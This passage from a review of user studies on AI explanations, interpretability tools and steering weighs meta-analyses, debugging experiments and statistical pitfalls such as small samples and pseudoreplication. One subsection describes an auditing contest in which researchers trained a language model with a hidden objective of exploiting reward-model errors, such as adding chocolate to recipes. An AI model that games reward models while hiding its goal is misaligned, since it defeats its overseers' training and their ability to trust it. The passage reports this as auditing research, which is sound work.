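| Unexplained AI | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people given AI recommendations with explanations would score 5 or 6 points higher than people working alone. About one of those points would come from the explanations and the rest from the recommendations.

Schemmer and colleagues report no effect from adding explanations to AI predictions, while Haag found a statistically significant one. The two results are compatible. The earlier analysis had only 999 participants for this comparison, so it could not rule out a small gain, and Haag's 7,706 participants allowed a more precise estimate. The analyses also define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score, such as "90% sure", as an explanation, whereas in Haag's analysis the AI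 without explanations sometimes gives one.

Explanations may have helped a lot in some experiments and done harm in others, which the average would not show. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Results were more uniform in Haag's larger collection of 68 comparisons. Without five outliers, the other 63 varied little more than expected by chance, around an average of 0.10. Removing outliers always makes a collection look more uniform, but here it barely changed the average.

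The gain may be smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering for instance whether the researchers described how they assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. Explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. For explained AI against no AI, however, the effect was larger in the low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

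Haag also compared types of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. These differences are not significant. Haag concludes that the type of explanation doesn't systematically affect performance, but that is too strong, because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21.

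Haag suggests that how much an explanation helps depends on how well it fits the task. For example, a counterfactual might help someone work out how to improve a loan application but slow down someone who has to sort hundreds of applications. This is plausible, and it would explain why no type of explanation is best overall. The meta-analysis couldn't test it because few of the experiments considered this fit.

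Schemmer and colleagues report that AI with explanations helped people much more with text (0.72 over people alone) than with tables of data (0.01). However, in seven of the eight comparisons with tables, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release. In the eighth, they predicted people's incomes, and AI with explanations helped considerably (0.78). The small average benefit with tables may therefore be due more to the difficulty of predicting what defendants will do than to the use of tables.

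Both meta-analyses include only classification tasks and measure only accuracy, so they would not capture a benefit such as the time that steering sliders saved Mallavarapu and Gu's participants.

### Person and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI's help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two acting alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39).

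When people working alone did better than the AI alone, people and AI together outperformed the people by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. In both, participants had help from an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect choice between the two |
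|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that people and the AI make mistakes independently. For hotel reviews, both would be wrong in 0.45 × 0.27 ≈ 12% of cases, so someone who always knew which to believe would score 88%. People came close to the calculated limit with the birds but stayed far below it with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. Someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong about one.

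Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that using either people or the AI alone would have been better than combining them, on the outcomes the researchers measured. Choosing between the two requires knowing in advance which is better, and that can change with a new model. Combinations fell short on tasks where the AI alone outperformed people, and there will probably be more such tasks as AI improves.

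The results did not differ significantly between experiments where the AI gave explanations and those where it didn't. This test is less direct than Haag's because the experiments also differ in other ways, but the two findings are consistent. Even when people working with an AI outperform both the AI and people alone, the explanations may not be the reason. In the beer-review task by Bansal and colleagues, people given explanations did better than the AI and better than people alone, who got 82% right according to figures Schemmer and colleagues collected. But the people given explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score.

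Only about a tenth of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled come from tasks in which people create something, such as a text or an image. In these tasks, people working with AI did on average 0.19 standard deviations better than people or AI alone, though the confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. People would mostly use steering for such tasks, so the losses in decision tasks may not apply to steering.

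### When easier tests point the wrong way

Measuring real decisions takes more effort than asking people to predict an AI's answers or rate its explanations. Buçinca and colleagues checked whether these easier measures would have led to the same conclusions, using two kinds of explanation for the meals. One showed four similar meals with known fat content, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

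In the easier test, called a proxy task, 183 other people saw each meal with an explanation and predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, participants judged the fat content themselves.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Real task** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
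| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, people trusted the similar meals more, and 62% said they preferred them. In the real task, people trusted the ingredient lists more, and 63% said they preferred those. A designer who relied on the proxy task's ratings would therefore have chosen an explanation that users of the real system liked less.

Ratings from the real task could also have misled the designer. People preferred the ingredient lists and found them more helpful, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes when the explanation showed similar meals. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two explanations because the AI was wrong about only a quarter of the meals. If the AI had made more mistakes, the similar meals would probably have led to better decisions than the ingredient lists.

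The evidence against using people's predictions as a stand-in for performance on the real task is weaker than the evidence against using their ratings. Predictions were equally accurate with both explanations, and so were decisions in the real task. However, people caught more of the AI's mistakes with one explanation than with the other, and the accuracy of their predictions did not reflect this difference.

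The proxy task may also have been a poor test of understanding. Participants saw the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting that the AI would be right, but they scored 64%.

Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer but can skip it in the real task. In a third study, 11 people did the real task while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. But they were mostly graduate students, while the other participants were online workers, so the groups may have differed for other reasons.

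The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. The experiments covered only one kind of task, so they show that proxy tasks and ratings can mislead, but not how often they do.

### Experts looking for faults in a model

Many interpretability tools are meant for engineers who want to know whether a model works for the right reasons. For example, a model trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays may learn to recognise a hospital's tag in the corner of the image if most of the arthritic knees in its training data came from that hospital. Such a misleading shortcut is called a spurious correlation. The model can score well on similar X-rays but fail on those from another hospital.

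Researchers can test whether a tool helps people notice a fault in a model by planting one. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two such tests. In the first, some participants see a faulty model's predictions with explanations, and a control group sees only the predictions. In the second, participants see explanations for two models that perform about equally well, one of them faulty, and choose the model they prefer.

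Experts can also misread the tools. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two interpretability tools and surveyed 197. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much and misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The results don't show whether they would find more faults without the tools.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played the role of quality testers at a company that sells software for classifying animals. They saw photographs of dogs, along with the breeds a model predicted and saliency maps made with one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

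For a sound model, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 with the three kinds of map. For a model trained partly on wrong labels, they were 1, 2 and 1, but people mostly rejected this model because they saw it name the wrong breeds. The maps mattered most for a model that had learned to rely on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended the model. Noticing something odd about a map evidently isn't always enough to make people reject a model. Participants might have relied more on the maps if they had known too little about dogs to check the predictions themselves.

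A second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), included a control group that saw only predictions and tested whether people need to know what fault to look for. The researchers added a marking, such as a tag or stripes, to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the marking to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

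The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, again judged models that classify dogs. Some of them knew that the model might rely on such a marking. Apart from the control group, they saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- saliency maps;
- concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that someone has chosen to test, such as stripes;
- the training images that most influenced the prediction.

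The table shows the median recommendation, where 1 means "definitely not" and 5 means "definitely".

| Display | Unwarned, sound model | Unwarned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the concept scores helped, and only when people knew what to look for. This is right if helping means getting people to reject the faulty model, because only the warned group with concept scores gave it a median rating below the midpoint. However, the unwarned groups with saliency maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, whereas the control group rated the two the same. That difference could be useful, because an engineer who becomes less sure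 about a model might investigate it further.

The training images lowered the unwarned group's rating of the sound model as much as its rating of the faulty one, so they made people more doubtful without helping them find the fault. A one-point difference between medians may also be noise. The warned control group rated the faulty model higher than the sound one, and no display can explain that difference.

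Concept scores probably work best when engineers have been warned what to look for, because someone has to choose the concepts. An engineer will test for a hospital tag only if they already suspect that it matters. Sparse autoencoders might help, since they find features without a list chosen in advance, but an engineer still has to spot the tag feature among thousands of others and realise that it shouldn't be there.

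### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a contest in which four teams of researchers tried to find a language model's hidden objective. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

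Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing replies, and searches of the training data, among other techniques.

The contest shows that people can find a hidden objective in a language model, at least when they have this much access. It is much weaker evidence that having less access caused one team to fail. If exactly one of the four teams was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with less access.

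The contest can't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed, because nobody randomly assigned teams to work with or without them. A team that found a revealing feature might also have found the objective by searching the training data. A fair test would give every team the same access, except that only half could use sparse autoencoders. Even with eight teams, Fisher's exact test would give a significant result only if all four teams with sparse autoencoders succeeded and all four without them failed. Researchers could get more information from the same number of teams by giving each team several models to investigate or recording how long the teams took.

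Software agents can also investigate models, which makes it cheaper to run many trials, but their results don't show how well a tool works for people. An agent can read thousands of feature descriptions without getting tired, so it may benefit from a tool that would overwhelm a person.

### Usability studies of sparse autoencoder tools

Researchers have also let people try tools for exploring sparse autoencoder features without measuring how well those people perform tasks with them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEfarer, a tool for engineers who want to know why a model puts texts into the wrong category. It ranks features by how closely they are linked to a particular mistake, such as labelling science articles as business news. An engineer can then look at the articles that activate the top features.

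Five PhD students who research interpretability tested SAEfarer. After a tutorial and some practice, each had 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles into four categories, and then gave an interview. They generally liked the tool and found the rankings helpful.

Participants' comments also revealed a problem that could affect performance. SAEfarer showed only a few words around the point where a feature was most active. When a feature was linked to many errors, participants sometimes thought the model's answer looked reasonable, but they couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong without seeing the whole article. One participant said the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs" (sparse autoencoders).

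This feedback is useful for improving SAEfarer, but it can't show that people find more errors with the tool, because all five participants used it and their correct findings weren't counted. One suggested question was which features are associated with the model's mistakes, and nobody could answer that without a tool that displays features. A comparison would need a question that people can also answer without SAEfarer, such as which kinds of articles the model gets wrong. Researchers could plant a known weakness in the model, then give some participants SAEfarer and others only the articles and a table of the model's errors.

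Similar tools have also been tested with few people. In *ConceptViz* (2025), 12 computer science students assessed how well the parts of a feature-exploration tool worked and how easy it was to use. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) held six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked the concepts that an image classifier shouldn't rely on. In *DECODE* (2026), three interpretability researchers diagnosed errors in automatic descriptions of features.

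The DECODE paper uses case studies instead of a controlled experiment because research on sparse autoencoders is young and the task requires a lot of specialist knowledge. Case studies are a sensible way to find out what experts need from a new tool. But the shortage of experts would be less of an obstacle to a controlled experiment if each expert worked on several models, some with the tool and some without it, in random order.

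## How small samples and repeated measurements limit the findings

Having each expert investigate several models helps by giving researchers more measurements, but it doesn't replace recruiting more experts. If three experts each diagnose ten models, all 30 results reflect the skills and habits of the same three people.

### The smallest effect a study can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. "Find" here means that a two-sided test gives p < 0.05. If n people each try both versions of a tool, the minimum detectable effect is approximately

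2.8 / √n

and if two separate groups of n people each try one version, it is approximately

2.8 × √(2/n)

Both values are in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the cut-off for significance, and 0.84, the extra distance that puts 80% of results beyond the cut-off. The exact values for small samples are slightly higher, at 0.81 for a paired comparison with 14 people and 0.63 for two groups of 40.

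By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The table shows how many people a study needs in total to have an 80% chance of finding each.

| True effect | Paired comparison | Two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 128 |
| 0.2 | 199 | 788 |

Many studies of explanations are too small to find medium effects. In the survey by Rong and colleagues, studies with separate groups usually have at least about 30 participants. Two groups of 15 can detect only effects of about 1.06 standard deviations or larger. Studies with experts are often smaller, and the survey mentions one with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists. By contrast, the four-week trial of relationship-seeking models had about 800 people use warm models and 800 use cold ones, enough to detect a difference as small as about 0.14 standard deviations.

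### What a null result from 14 people means

Bo and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived control between the steered chatbots and the plain one. Suppose the differences between each person's ratings of the two chatbots being compared had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale. With 14 participants, the study would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of about 1.2 points. If steering raised perceived control by 0.75 points, a medium effect, a study of this size would detect it only about 41% of the time.

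(The researchers' own tests were one-sided, which makes effects easier to detect, but corrected for three comparisons, which makes them harder to detect. The minimum detectable effect comes out at roughly 0.9, so the conclusion is the same.)

Even if the 14 participants had rated both chatbots the same on average, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.87 to 0.87 points. To show that steering makes no important difference, researchers need an interval that excludes every difference they would consider important. Narrowing the interval to ±0.3 points would require about 100 participants.

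### Why significant results tend to be too large

In a paired comparison of 14 people, an observed effect size must be at least 0.58 to be significant. If the true effect size is 0.3, about 18% of such studies would find a significant improvement, and all of those would report an effect at least 1.9 times the true one. If researchers emphasise the significant results and neglect the others, readers will overestimate the effect even though every calculation is correct.

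In the first study of the trait chart, people with the chart reported more trust after the chat (p = 0.042), but the true difference may well be smaller than the observed one of about 0.46 standard deviations. With groups of 42 and 38 people, a difference had to be at least about 0.45 standard deviations to be significant. The same caution applies to the 14-person study, in which only one of four ratings, expected persistence, rose significantly.

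### Fourteen people or 84 turns

Bo and colleagues also reported correlations between participants' stated preferences and the chatbots' replies. For the learning chatbot, the correlation was 0.26 with p = 0.06. Together, these two numbers reveal how many data points went into the calculation, because the p-value comes from

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

The data points behind the correlation of r = 0.26 (p = 0.06) must be conversation turns, not people. For that r to give that p-value, n would have to be about 53, and the study had only 14 participants. They averaged 5.93 turns with the learning chatbot, or 83 in total. The researchers dropped the first two turns of each conversation from this analysis, which leaves 55.

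Treating repeated measurements of one person as if they were independent is called pseudoreplication. A participant who wants expensive gifts has the same stated preference in all six turns of a conversation, and the chatbot's third list of gifts probably resembles its second. The sixth turn therefore adds much less information than a new participant would.

The design effect estimates how much information is lost:

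design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of turns per person and ρ is the correlation between turns from the same person. Participants had 84 turns with the slider in total, an average of six each. Bo and colleagues don't report ρ, but if it were 0.5, for illustration, the design effect would be 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, and the 84 turns would carry about as much information as 84 / 3.5 = 24 independent ones. That number would range from 84 at ρ = 0 to no more than 14 at ρ = 1.

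The table recalculates the p-values for 24 and 14 independent data points.

| Correlation | r | Reported p | p with 24 | p with 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider: strength and output | 0.54 | < 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| Learning: strength and output | 0.40 | < 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Slider: preference and output | 0.46 | < 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Calibration: preference and output | 0.59 | < 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
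| Learning: preference and output | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The recalculation discounts the first two rows too heavily, because the steering strength could change during a conversation. Repeated turns lose less information when both quantities vary from turn to turn.

The last column is also pessimistic for the other rows. If researchers averaged each participant's replies and correlated the 14 averages with the stated preferences, averaging would cancel some of the noise and raise the correlation. With six turns and ρ = 0.5, the slider's correlation of 0.46 would rise to about 0.60, which gives p ≈ 0.02 for 14 people, matching the result for 24 independent turns.

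With 24 independent data points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.46 runs from 0.07 to 0.73. The slider's replies therefore probably matched participants' preferences to some extent, but the evidence is much weaker than p < 0.001 suggests.

The comparison with the plain chatbot is even less certain. Its replies correlated at 0.11 with participants' preferences. Bo and colleagues conclude that the steered chatbots did better, but they report no test of the difference. A rough test of 0.46 against 0.11, with 24 independent data points for each, gives p ≈ 0.2. They do call the study exploratory, write that the findings "cautiously suggest" an advantage, and recommend larger studies.

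The reported average of 5.25 turns per participant with the plain chatbot can't be right for 14 people, because it implies a total of 73.5 turns. It would fit 12 people with 63 turns in total. Data from two people may be missing, or the figure may be a misprint.

### How to analyse repeated measurements

The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which gives each participant their own deviation from the average. For the chatbots, it could look like this:

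output = b₀ + b₁ × preference + person + task + remainder

The "person" term captures whatever makes all of one participant's replies score high or low. The model estimates ρ, the similarity between a person's turns, from the data, so nobody has to assume its value. The uncertainty of b₁ then reflects the number of people as well as the number of turns.

The "task" term matters because each participant did a different task with each chatbot. Only three or four people used the slider to choose gifts, for example, and another three or four to pick recipes. In the automated tests, the model's unsteered suggestions already leaned towards adults rather than children, and most participants' recipe preferences did too. Such a coincidence can raise a correlation calculated over all four tasks, even if steering does nothing. It would affect the plain chatbot too, so it probably doesn't explain the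 whole difference between the chatbots.

A mixed-effects model can't make up for a lack of participants. With 14 people, its estimate of how much people differ would be imprecise. Averaging each person's turns and analysing the 14 averages is simpler and makes the sample size obvious.

### Texts are a sample too

Researchers who study steered text usually want their conclusions to apply beyond the texts they showed participants. Those texts are therefore a sample too, and a study with many readers can still have too few texts.

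The psychologist Herbert Clark called this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Suppose researchers compare how quickly people recognise nouns and verbs, using 20 of each. If their test treats only the people as a sample, a significant result means that new people would probably show the same difference with the same 40 words. The result doesn't show that other nouns and verbs would produce the difference, because the 20 nouns may happen to be unusually familiar. Clark argued that researchers who want to generalise to the language must treat the words as a random sample too.

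In the six-emotion experiment, Diallo and colleagues collected ratings from 190 readers, but the texts came from only 19 prompts, with one text for each combination of prompt, emotion and steering strength. Each prompt had 43 texts, including the unsteered one, for a total of 817. The power analysis and the main significance tests treat the participants as the sample and leave the prompts out.

Ten people read each set of texts. If the model wrote an especially revolting complaint, all ten would probably rate it high for disgust, so their ratings are not independent evidence about steering. The design effect applies here as well, with m as the number of readers per prompt. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 190 readers would provide as much information as about 68 independent readers. Adding readers to the same 19 prompts could never raise this effective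 sample size above 19 / 0.2 = 95.

Having only 19 prompts probably doesn't threaten the main result. If the effect of steering varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on a scale from 0 to 7, an average over 19 prompts would have a standard error of 2 / √19 ≈ 0.46. Disgust ratings rose by 4.11 points between no steering and full strength, about nine times that standard error. But joy ratings fell from 4.63 to 3.83 at the highest strength, which is less than twice the standard error, so the fall could be due to the choice of prompts. Small differences between neighbouring strengths are equally uncertain.

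More prompts with fewer readers each would have made better use of the same participants. With 95 prompts and two readers per prompt, the design effect would be 1.2 at the same ρ, making the 190 readers equivalent to about 158 independent readers. The ratings of any single text would be less reliable, but the estimate of steering's average effect would be more precise. The analysis could then use a mixed-effects model with a term for each reader and another for each prompt.

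Diallo and colleagues acknowledge that 19 prompts with one reply each don't test longer conversations. Other studies also used few texts, even when they had many participants. The second study of the trait chart had 246 participants but only one set of instructions for the assistant and one for the role-play character. The four-week trial avoids this problem because every participant produced new conversations, but they all used the same steering vector. A trial with one vector can measure that vector's effects precisely but provides little evidence about whether another vector for warmth would have the same effects.

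### How researchers justify their samples

In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), Peters and Carman reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. They looked for any reason given for the sample size, such as a power analysis, a comparison with similar studies or a limited budget. For interviews, a reason could be saturation, the point at which further participants bring up nothing new. They found no reason in 88.2% of the papers, including all 27 that were purely qualitative. Only 5% of the papers described their research as preliminary or exploratory.

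Peters and Carman also checked how broadly the papers stated their conclusions. They found that 68.2% made at least one claim that went beyond the population studied, such as a claim about people or users in general. A paper counted as generalising if it contained a single broad sentence in its abstract, results, discussion or conclusion, even if it was more careful elsewhere. The figure therefore measures how common broad wording is, not how many main conclusions are wrong.

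If researchers matched their claims to their evidence, broader claims would tend to come with larger samples. Peters and Carman found a correlation of 0.17 between sample size and breadth of claims in the 126 quantitative papers (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.34, p = 0.061), which is compatible with no relationship or a moderate one. They report this as no evidence of a relationship, but the correlation became significant when they excluded papers that had not yet passed peer review (p = 0.027). Researchers with larger samples may be somewhat more likely to generalise, but sample size explains little of how broadly they write.

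### Who takes part

A larger sample gives a more precise answer about the population it comes from, but it doesn't make that population broader. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed over 200 user studies and found that most sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. Most also showed no sign that the researchers had considered cultural differences in the explanations people want.

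Peters and Carman have reason to expect users from different cultures to react differently to AI explanations. In psychological experiments, people from individualist cultures, such as the United States, tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs or character, while people from collectivist cultures, such as India or Korea, more often pointed to social roles and circumstances. An interface that tells users what a classifier "thinks" may therefore suit the first group better than one that describes the classifier's task and rules. Peters and Carman acknowledge that they know of no study that has tested for such differences in reactions to AI explanations, so this remains a hypothesis.

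The steering studies also have fairly narrow samples. Bo and colleagues recruited participants in the United States and Canada, and the four-week trial took place in Britain. The readers in the six-emotion experiment were somewhat more varied: 62% identified with Western or European culture, 28% with African culture, and only 4% with Asian culture. All of these readers were native English speakers, and about 70% had a university degree. People elsewhere might judge differently which texts sound angry or how warm a chatbot can be before it seems intrusive.

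### Missing tests and missing details

Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (2025), reviewed 42 papers in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. Most had no more than ten participants. In 29, the researchers did not test for statistical significance, and none had preregistered the evaluation (published the planned analysis before collecting data). Most papers also left out where the study took place and whether participants were paid, which makes problems with sampling harder to spot.

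Half of the papers reported a positive effect of the explanations, and 15 of these 21 had no significance test. Babakov and colleagues add that studies without a test were more likely to report positive effects than studies with one (15 of 28, or 54%, against 6 of 13, or 46%). These samples are too small for the difference to mean much.

Many studies had nothing to compare the explanations with, a more basic problem that significance tests would not have solved. In 16 papers, the professionals assessed one explanation method on its own. Only two papers compared AI with explanations to AI without them. Preregistration would be especially useful for small studies, because chance differences are larger in small samples and researchers who can choose among many outcomes will usually find one that looks impressive.

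### What small studies are good for

Small studies are well suited to finding faults in a tool. If a fault affects a share p of users, the probability that at least one of n participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 14 participants resemble the eventual users, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them will encounter a fault that affects one user in five, and a 77% chance for a fault that affects one in ten. Developers don't need to know exactly how common a fault is before they fix it, so testing a prototype on hundreds of people would often be a waste.

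The interviews by Bo and colleagues revealed several faults. The learning chatbot gave users no way to correct its guess about their preference, and two participants said they wanted one. One of the two also wanted personalisation "for certain things, but not others", so that preferences from private life would not carry over into work. The four rating questions could not have captured this unless the researchers had already thought to ask about it.

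Interviews also show the range of reasons behind people's choices. Some participants liked the slider because they could set one preference and explain the rest in words. One preferred the learning chatbot because they could "dump" their thoughts and leave the rest to the system. So a single interface may not suit everyone.

The same data can't show how many users hold each view. Six of the 14 participants gave the slider their highest rating for future use, five chose the learning chatbot and three chose calibration. The share of similar people who would favour the slider could therefore be from about 18% to 71%. A problem mentioned by only one participant could affect fewer than 1% of users or as many as a third.

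Conclusions from small studies should therefore state what participants did and said, without estimating how common it is or ranking the tools. Peters and Carman recommend the past tense and explicit limits, for example "many participants preferred" instead of "users prefer". Bo and colleagues are careful about their correlations but less careful in their discussion, where they write that calibration "suits users with stable preferences". Their interviews support a narrower claim, that participants who liked calibration generally described their preferences as stable. A larger study could test the broader claim by asking people how stable their preferences are before they try the chatbots, then checking whether their answers predict which chatbot they choose.
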